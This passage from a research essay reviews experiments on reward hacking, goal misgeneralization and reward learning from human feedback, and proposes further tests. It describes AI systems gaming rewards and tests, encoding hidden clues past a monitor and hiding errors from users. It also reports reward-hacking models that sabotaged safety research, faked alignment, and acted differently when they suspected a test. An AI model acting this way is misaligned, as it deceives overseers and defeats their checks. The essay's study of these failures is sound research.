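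Three experiments compared the two methods, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The feedback rewarded correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then a poor program that passed them. The MONA model got a lower training score but did better on a separate set of good tests.

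In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made each decision from its summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide clues about nationality in the wording of its summaries, where a monitor didn't notice them, and it scored higher than would be possible without that information. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't change.

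In the third experiment, an agent in a gridworld was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both boxes into the hole and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking.

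The overseer must base approval on a prediction, not on what actually follows. In a variation on the loan experiment, approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the reward hacking returned. This conflicts with the idea, favoured by Leike and colleagues, that people should judge only outcomes. Judging only outcomes avoids rewarding the means themselves, but it rewards any hidden strategy that makes the outcome look good.

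MONA's main drawback is that the agent's foresight can't go much beyond the overseer's. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can usually detect and correct reward hacking. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming experiment, for instance, a model could write a program that hard-codes the expected answer to each test.

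MONA makes the distinction between objectives and strategies matter less, without identifying what people want for its own sake. It uses a restriction that designers choose in advance and feedback can't alter, so it is a hand-designed safety prior that works together with human feedback, much as Krakovna proposed for side effects. If that restriction proves necessary, Krakovna would be right that learning alone doesn't solve the problem, though Leike may still be right that it can be solved.

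### When people can't see what happened

All these remedies assume that people see everything they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people see only part of it. In one example, an assistant that installs software can hide error messages from the user, who sees only a log.

Suppose a failed installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses another 5. When the log shows no error and no success, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. The user therefore expects a loss of 2 points when the log shows neither, compared with 5 when it shows an error. Training on the user's choices then teaches the assistant to hide its errors. It no longer rewards hiding once the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

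Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If the installation is unlikely to succeed, the assistant should stop without trying. But a suspicious user may take its silence for a hidden failure, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation openly, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their model. Their Theorem 4.5 assumes unlimited comparisons and that each state always looks the same to people. If the policy that looks best is not truly the best, then compared with a truly best policy it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that people overestimate it more, while it looks at least as good to them. Overjustification means that people underestimate it less, while it does worse in reality. The proof uses the fact that, on average,

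apparent score − true score = overestimation − underestimation

The policy that looks best has an apparent score at least as high as that of the truly best policy, but a lower true score. The difference between its apparent and true scores is therefore larger, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best policy.

One reply is to model what people believe, as Marklund and Van Roy do for expectations about the future. If the learner knows that the user took a silent log to mean "it probably didn't try", it can treat the user's judgement as a response to that belief rather than to the hidden failure. In some of Lang and colleagues' examples, this recovers the true scores completely, and small mistakes about the user's beliefs cause only small errors.

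In other examples, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that it did, the learner can add 9 points to the reward for success with messages off and subtract 1 point from the reward for success with messages on without changing the user's expected reward. No comparison can then reveal the mistake, and an assistant trained on the false reward would switch off the messages every time. More generally, Theorem 5.1 shows that two reward functions are indistinguishable if the difference between them averages out to the same constant for everything that people might see.

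People don't assign probabilities to entire histories, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". In an experiment they cite, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and some evaluators thought it had grasped the ball. A learner with a model of this belief could credit grasping instead of hovering, so hovering would no longer be rewarded. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover people's true scores if people's beliefs vary enough across the cases they judge.

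Lang and Forré acknowledge that developers don't have a list of the features people think in. They show that a richer model of beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can, and they suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical, and they leave the experiments to others. Their approach also relies on an assumption about people that can't be learned from feedback, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

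### Wanting approval and wanting the result

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a more basic objection in a 2022 essay. Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable system on human feedback across a wide range of tasks. One possible system pursues the results that people intend, and another pursues high ratings. Both behave the same way and receive the same feedback wherever people judge correctly, but the second can score higher by exploiting their mistakes. Penalising the deceptions that people catch may only teach it to avoid getting caught.

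This reverses the problem with Alice, because people now have to infer the system's goal from its behaviour. The equivalent of the pill would be a situation where the intended result no longer leads to approval. But if people can tell that a result is bad, they will withhold approval, and both systems will avoid it. Developers could try to convince the system that nobody is watching, but a capable system may recognise the test. Claude behaved much better in the shutdown scenario when it thought it was being tested.

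Modelling people's beliefs could remove the extra reward for fooling them, but the two systems would then receive identical feedback, so the feedback still wouldn't separate them. Training only on tasks that people can judge reliably has the same limitation. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a deception over many steps, but a MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a model might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

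Cotra's conclusion applies to companies that take no specific countermeasures. The argument about identical feedback doesn't show that training will produce a system that wants approval. If both goals fit the feedback equally well, which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias, including what it learned before it received feedback. Developers can try to influence that bias, for example by training the model on documents that explain why honesty matters when nobody is checking. An impact penalty would limit the damage either system could do, but it wouldn't make training more likely to produce the system that wants the intended result.

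## Do trained systems in fact treat means as ends?

Some trained systems do treat means as ends, but the clearest example is an agent trained without human feedback. A system may seek the means for several reasons, which have different implications for the dispute between Krakovna and Leike.

Suppose the household robot picks up cups and won't let go of them. The reward model may have wrongly learned from people's comparisons to reward gripping. Or it may have rewarded only deliveries, but the robot gripped a cup before every delivery in training and so learned to treat gripping as a goal. Or the robot may have learned no such goal, and held on because something in that day's instructions suggested it should.

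Krakovna and Leike disagreed about whether a system would misread people in this way. If a robot can learn the wrong goal from the right reward, better feedback alone might not prevent the problem.

### Reward models that pay for progress

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues observed people rewarding a means to an end. In the Atari driving game Enduro, an agent has to pass other cars, but it rarely manages this by trying actions at random. The human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. An agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained by a standard method on the game's own score.

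Rewarding the means helped in Enduro, but Marklund and colleagues use a simple example to show that it can also lead to very bad outcomes. Enduro may have been a safe case because the raters rewarded progress, and a car that stays behind another makes none. The raters also kept judging new clips as the agent learned, so they could have stopped rewarding behaviour that did not lead to the intended end.

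A reward model may learn to reward means even when the comparisons it is trained on don't account for later rewards. In some of Christiano and colleagues' robot simulations, a program compared pairs of clips and chose the one with the higher total true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be because the reward model rewarded any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. That could happen because steps towards a reward often appear in the same clip as the reward.

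Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward models that fit comparisons for the wrong reasons. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons, again answered according to the true reward, and then trained robots on that model.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
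|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it toward the back of the patient's head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to give points for moving the spoon in that direction, and the trained robot moved it past the mouth and behind the head. The reward model gave this robot 277 points on average, but only 124 to a robot trained on the true reward. The robot had therefore learned to score highly, and the fault was in the reward model.

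This reward model was wrong about the preferences, but it didn't treat a means as an end, because moving the spoon back was only correlated with success and wasn't a means to it. A program gave the answers, so the experiment can't show what happens when the people answering anticipate the future. It does show that developers can't rule out a badly wrong reward model by checking how well it predicts comparisons.

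In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the robot's distance from the target and the size of its actions. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, such as the angles of the robot's joints, the trained robot did much better. Removing those inputs was a way of building in knowledge by hand, so the result supports Krakovna's general idea that designers can supply something the comparisons don't. But the researchers knew which inputs to remove because they had the true reward, which developers who rely on human feedback don't have.

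### A wrong goal from a correct reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the correct reward throughout training and then changed the environment. In the video game CoinRun, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. In later tests with the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

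Another game had keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test the ratio was reversed, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all of them before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

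The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues treated keys, a means to reward, as an end, even though the reward was correctly specified. They suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent came across them more often than it earned reward.

An agent that scores badly in a new environment might simply be confused. To check for this, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path, τ:

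p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over fixed rules of behaviour d

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. Under this definition, an agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its true reward is low but p_agt is higher than p_dev, meaning that it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small gridworld, one agent went to the place where its target had been during training. Its path was about 8 million times more probable under the goal explanation than under the fixed-rule explanation. Another agent got stuck, and its path was about 20 times more probable under the fixed-rule explanation.

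This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they tested possible goals directly. The agent's goal might have been to run right or to reach the wall where the coin always stood. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the program that estimates the value of each state gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

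More varied training often solved the problem. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then learned to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, as an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

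Like the pill that gave Alice the health benefits of vegetables, these extra levels separate the means from the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as mostly "distinguishing", since an agent that pursues keys will behave differently from one that pursues chests. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests mostly don't distinguish the two. Developers therefore have to guess which goals an agent might confuse before they can design levels to separate them.

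Leike hoped that people could judge outcomes and leave the agent to work out the means. The key-collecting agent was rewarded for outcomes in this way, but it still came to seek the means for its own sake. Leike and colleagues had recognised the general problem in their 2018 paper and called it the reward-result gap. A correct reward model may therefore not be enough, though the agent's behaviour doesn't settle whether human feedback can identify what people want.

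### Instrumental behaviour in language models

A language model may pick up useless keys without any training on the game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving around a grid always collected the key and reached the goal when a locked door blocked its way. In a setting where the key was useless, it still picked the key up in 17% of runs. When one of two paths had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time.

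The agent may simply have associated keys with progress, since text about games often describes keys opening things. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) argues more generally that behaviour that looks instrumental in such tests may come from learned associations or ambiguous instructions.

In their 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He and colleagues introduced a broader test, InstrumentalEval, to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 scenarios cover behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, deceiving people and self-copying, and another language model judges the answers.

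*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used it to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model learned first from example replies, then from preferences between replies, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
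| After example replies | 25.0% |
| After preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The increase after preference training is only weak evidence for Krakovna's claim. The model's answers became instrumental in 18 scenarios and stopped being instrumental in 8. If the training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time. Preferences can come from AI models instead of people, so even a real increase wouldn't necessarily be due to human feedback.

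The fall by the final stage is better supported. Between the first and final stages, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and only 3 started. The rate also fell in a larger model of the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. But the test capped every response at 1,024 tokens. If later versions of the model reasoned for longer, as often happens in this kind of training, some responses may have reached the limit before proposing anything harmful.

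The results also depend on the judge. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 88% of the final model's answers but only 55% of those from step 200, where the rate was highest.

Some of the scenarios also invite the behaviour they test for. In one, an AI system is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt asks for its plans, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. A model that proposes something underhand may just be answering the question. Every version of the model received the same prompts, so the wording alone can't explain the changes, but training could have made the model more or less responsive to that wording.

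Context can also change which goal an agent pursues. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it, but they often drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already done so. In the earlier *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, some agents that were asked to state their goal after long runs described a mixture of their assigned goal and an instrumental or competing one. These agents drifted without any new training, so their mistakes aren't evidence that human feedback had taught them the wrong goal.

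### When cheating spreads

Training can teach a model more than the behaviour it rewards. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned reward hacking in the company's own coding environments, passing tests without solving the problems. The models then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned.

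In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this spread in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail. The prompt hinted at two ways to cheat: stopping the program before the tests ran, and writing the expected answers into the code.

They then measured misbehaviour outside coding, including in a variation on the blackmail scenario and a test where the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to cheat. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the difference must come from training, even if the scenarios encouraged misbehaviour.

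The reward came from a program, so the behavior didn't result from a reward model's errors about what people want. The program's tests mistakenly rewarded cheating on code, but they never rewarded framing a colleague. Learning from human feedback could have a similar problem if people reward replies that fool them, but this experiment didn't test that. Attempts to reproduce the spread from cheating to behavior like framing a colleague have had mixed results in other open models.

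### Describing the cheat as permitted

MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny got the same result with a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Their models' misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

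The reward was the same with and without this sentence, but the models learned different things from it. Rewarded cheating is evidence that the model should get a high score whatever the developers want, but if the model had permission to cheat, the behaviour is also consistent with following instructions. The sentence therefore works much like a safety prior, by making a harmless explanation of the rewarded behaviour more plausible. Adding it took almost no human effort, though it didn't stop the cheating.

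In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on models trained with example replies. In one experiment, a user proposed the right answer to a maths problem, and the example reply praised the user and agreed. Because the user was always right, the examples fitted both "agree when the user is right" and "always agree". When the researchers stated in the training prompts that the user was correct, the model was usually less likely to agree with wrong answers after training.

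In another experiment, every restaurant review that mentioned ambience had a high rating, much as every coin in CoinRun was at the end of the level. Training on these reviews made the model worse at rating reviews where the pattern was reversed. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding an instruction during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience, then removing it for the test. The instruction separated the two explanations without new training reviews, whereas CoinRun needed new training levels.

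The method is sensitive to wording. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". People also have to know the unwanted pattern before they can describe it. Instructions about unrelated subjects did much worse.

Jose and Stastny then tried putting the permission into documents used to train the model before reinforcement learning. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. After this training, the model described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But once it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to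 0.36 for the others.

The documents did shape later learning when they introduced a new idea. In a separate experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions relied more on consequences. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create an association but are less able to override one the model already has, such as a link between cheating and being bad. This would also fit Li and colleagues' success with cheese preferences, which had no strong prior link to American culture. However, Jose and Stastny tested only one model, and the documents had made it somewhat more misaligned on one test before it learned to cheat.

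Even permission in the prompt may hide a problem instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on bad examples with prompts that permitted the behavior did well in standard tests but could misbehave when a new prompt resembled the training prompt, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. The models seem to have learned partly when to misbehave, rather than simply a better goal. The effect was weaker when the training used the model's own replies or included written reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably had both features, so the problem may be smaller there.

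Adding good examples had the same limitation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that a reward-hacking model was misaligned only in some contexts after they trained it on human feedback. People who compared only that model's ordinary chat replies could have concluded that the feedback training had worked.

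## What experiments would test the two claims?

Published experiments come close to testing both claims, but each leaves out something the dispute depends on. In 2018 Krakovna and Leike rated the strength of the arguments without predicting any measurements, so experimenters would first have to agree on which results would count against each view. Leike and colleagues wrote that reward modeling was not guaranteed to succeed, which left room for such a test.

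### Counting the judgements that a penalty saves

If a safety prior saves human data, a model trained with one should reach a given rate of harm after fewer human judgements than an otherwise identical model trained without one. Office agents would be good subjects because SABENCH lists the authorised changes for each task, so a program can count the unauthorised ones.

Experimenters start with four sizes of language model from one family, before any safety training. People read pairs of recorded runs and choose the one they would prefer from an assistant, until there are 8,000 comparisons. The experimenters then train copies of each model on 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 of these comparisons, using

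total = task reward + learned reward − β × number of items changed

For some copies β is zero, so they can learn about side effects only from people. Everything else stays the same.

The penalty counts every change, whether or not the user authorised it. If the penalty used the benchmark's list, it would contain the answers to the test, and the list would be human data that nobody counted. The total for human data should also include any judgements people make while choosing β.

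Another group of copies gets a wrong prior, such as a penalty for every document the agent reads. This group shows whether the content of the penalty matters, and how much feedback it takes to overcome a bad one. OpenAI's study of fictional scenarios shows why this control is needed. On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs did best and the one that had read about badly behaved AIs did worst, as expected. But on a benchmark of concern for people's well-being, both models beat the unmodified one, and the model that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. Without the model that had read about bad behaviour, the researchers could easily have credited the improvement to the good examples.

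The results go on a graph of harm against the number of human judgements, with a second graph for completed tasks, since an agent that does nothing causes no harm. If Leike's case for pure learning is right, the prior will matter less in larger models, which should already have the concepts they need. The best way to check this is to pick a harm rate and compare the number of judgements each group needs to reach it. The vertical gap between the curves is a poor measure, because if large models rarely cause harm under any training, the gap will be small even if the prior still saves most of the feedback. For example, if the smallest model gets down to 10% harm after 1,000 judgements with the penalty and 4,000 without it, the penalty saves 75% of the judgements. If the largest model needs 200 and 220, the saving is 9%.

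The experiments also need to test the agents on dangers that the penalty doesn't cover, such as the spa booking that could harm a pregnant guest. The penalty could still affect the result indirectly. If it handles the easy cases, people's comparisons may teach the model more about the hard ones. But if people keep judging new runs as the agent learns, they will see fewer accidents from a penalised agent, and the model may not learn a general lesson about harm.

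| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The penalty saves a similar share of judgements at every size, and the wrong penalty saves none | Krakovna's proposal |
| The saving disappears in the largest models, which need few judgements with or without the penalty | Leike's hope for pure learning |
| The saving disappears, but the largest models still need many judgements | Neither |
| The wrong penalty saves as much as the right one | Neither, because the safety content made no difference |
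| Feedback alone prevents more of the unlisted harms than feedback with the penalty | Pure learning, at least for unforeseen dangers |

Krakovna and Leike both accepted that each effect exists, so the experiment would mainly test which is larger.

In their work on model spec midtraining, Li and colleagues have come closest to producing these curves, but they used model-written examples. Both models they tested this way had about 32 billion parameters, so the curves can't show what happens as models grow. OpenAI's study used one model size and no human feedback, and Mu and colleagues tested only one amount when they matched the number of human labels.

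### How many runs are enough

Suppose the true rate of unauthorised changes is 15% without the penalty, about the SABENCH average, and 10% with it. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The standard formula for the number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

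where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.10, n is about 680. Telling 5% from 3% takes about 1,500.

Testing whether the gap shrinks as models get larger takes more runs because it requires comparing two differences. If the rates are 15% and 10% for a small model and 10% in both conditions for a large one, each of the four combinations of model and condition needs about 1,250 runs.

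These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they aren't if many tasks come from the same template with the names changed. An agent that mishandles one refund request will probably mishandle the next. The required number then goes up by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per template and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each condition needs about 1,300 runs from 130 templates. Fifty templates could never be worth more than 500 independent runs, however often the agent repeated them. Using the same templates in every condition makes up for part of this loss, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

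Even 680 independent runs test only one trained model. Another model trained the same way from a different random starting point might behave differently, so experimenters also have to repeat the training. Four sizes, three versions of the penalty, six amounts of feedback and three repeats come to 216 trained models and nearly 147,000 test runs. Programs can score all the runs, and the same 8,000 human comparisons can be used for every model.

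### Cutting the link between means and end

The dispute about objectives and strategies requires a different experiment. People would teach a reward while a means reliably leads to an end, and the experimenters would then break that connection.

The experiments would need only a simple game in which the agent needs a key to reach a treasure behind a locked door. Experimenters would first tell participants that the treasure is worth $50, each step costs $1 and the key is worth nothing in itself. The experimenters would then know the true reward and could check what the program has learned. Knox and colleagues used this approach in their delivery game, where they described the rewards as sums of money and let people play before judging any clips. The drawback is that people may find it easier to convey a goal somebody has just explained to them than their own wishes.

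People then compare short clips, many of which show the key but not the treasure. The clips should vary in length, because the standard method can't learn from equally long clips whether a step costs or earns a dollar.

The experimenters learn a reward in three ways, each using the same amount of people's time. They use the standard choice model, Marklund and Van Roy's model with expectations, and a method in which people explain some of their choices in words and a language model uses the explanations to help fit the reward.

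The explanations should answer an open question, such as "Why did you choose this clip?" Asking whether the key would matter if the door were open would reveal what the experimenters already know, and developers often won't know which things are means to an end.

Next, the experimenters leave the door open and place the key away from the route to the treasure. An old agent might collect the key out of habit, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did despite a correct reward, so the experimenters train new agents from scratch in this version of the game, one for each learned reward and one for the true reward. Leike and colleagues point out that a separate reward model lets researchers distinguish its errors from the agent's. Here the experimenters could also check the score the reward model gives for holding the key.

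The longest detour the agent will take for the useless key shows how much the learned reward overvalues it. If the learned reward deducts one point per step, and the agent will go six steps out of its way for the key but not eight, collecting the key must add between six and eight points.

An unnecessary detour does little harm, so a second version should recreate the conditions that Marklund and colleagues think are dangerous, where the treasure appears only rarely and the agent can hold the key for as long as it likes. They describe such a case from earlier work on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This example shows the failure, but not whether a better model of people's choices would have prevented it.

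The results would favor Leike if the agents learned to ignore the useless key after a practical amount of feedback, without anyone labelling it as a means. Success with the standard model would be the strongest evidence for him. If only the model with expectations succeeded, Leike would be right that the problem can be solved, but the solution would depend on designers choosing the right account of how people judge clips. The results would support Krakovna's doubts if all three methods kept rewarding the key, or if they stopped only after designers labelled which objects were means.

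With unlimited data, the model with expectations should do at least as well as the standard one because, as Marklund and Van Roy note, it becomes the standard model when the expectations are all set to zero. Experiments should therefore test how it does with a realistic amount of data. Their simulation needed about 15,000 choices, while Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 usable comparisons from 50 people. On those comparisons, the average prediction error was 0.62 for the standard model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so neither predicted people very well. A fair test would also have to fix the choice of clips in advance, because Knox and colleagues collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the standard model, which otherwise led to worse behaviour than acting at random.

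The wording of the comparison question could matter too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* asked one group "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording moved people slightly towards judging only the reward inside the clip. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. Each group had only nine people. The researchers also tested the learned rewards in the same game people had judged, so they never checked what happens when a means no longer leads to its end.

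*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* did break the link by removing the door. Three-quarters of the agent's wrong moves were then towards the useless key. With only 100 runs, the true rate at which it picks up the key could be anywhere from about 11% to 26%. More importantly, the agent's goal came from a prompt, so the experiment doesn't test rewards learned from people.

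Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a learned reward still works in environments the learner hasn't seen. Their program first collects demonstrations in each available environment, then asks for more in the environments where new demonstrations would most reduce the uncertainty that matters for the other environments. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. A similar program could choose which versions of the key game to show people. But their program learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Its main guarantees also assume that the demonstrator follows the best policy, apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

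### Limits of testing on present models

Human data would be the main expense. If reading and comparing two office runs takes two minutes, 8,000 comparisons take 267 hours. Demonstrations can cost more. Villin and colleagues note that in robotics each one requires a skilled operator. Tired people also give worse data. The researchers who varied the question's wording also taught people to calculate regret in one game, then asked them to judge another. The training didn't make people's answers fit the regret model better, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the reason.

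Simulated people would be much cheaper than real ones, and they are good enough for finding faults in the software. They can't settle the dispute about ends and means, because that dispute is partly about which choice formula real people follow, and a simulated person follows whatever formula the programmer wrote.

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and OpenAI's researchers list this as something later studies should control for. The risk is greatest when one condition mentions safety more than another. A numerical penalty on ordinary office work gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested than a constitution does, but experimenters should still compare the conditions on tasks taken from real use.

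*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) makes the general point that harm rates show how often a behaviour occurs, but not why. A penalised agent might have a lower harm rate because it understands side effects better, or because it makes fewer changes of any kind. Asking each model to judge recorded runs, as well as carry out tasks, would help to separate these explanations.

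A trend across four sizes of one model family might not hold in other families, so the experiment should include at least two. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measured how 12 features of a situation affected the behaviour of 23 language models, and found that the effects of assigning a particular goal were more consistent within model families than between them.

Stronger systems are a harder problem because, as Yudkowsky worries on Arbital, no test would settle the matter before it became critical. Experimenters could reduce the problem by using smaller models to predict how many judgements the prior will save in the largest one, and publishing the prediction before training it. A failed prediction would be good reason to distrust the trend for even larger models. Success would provide some evidence about the next size up, but much less about a system that could deceive the people judging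 it.
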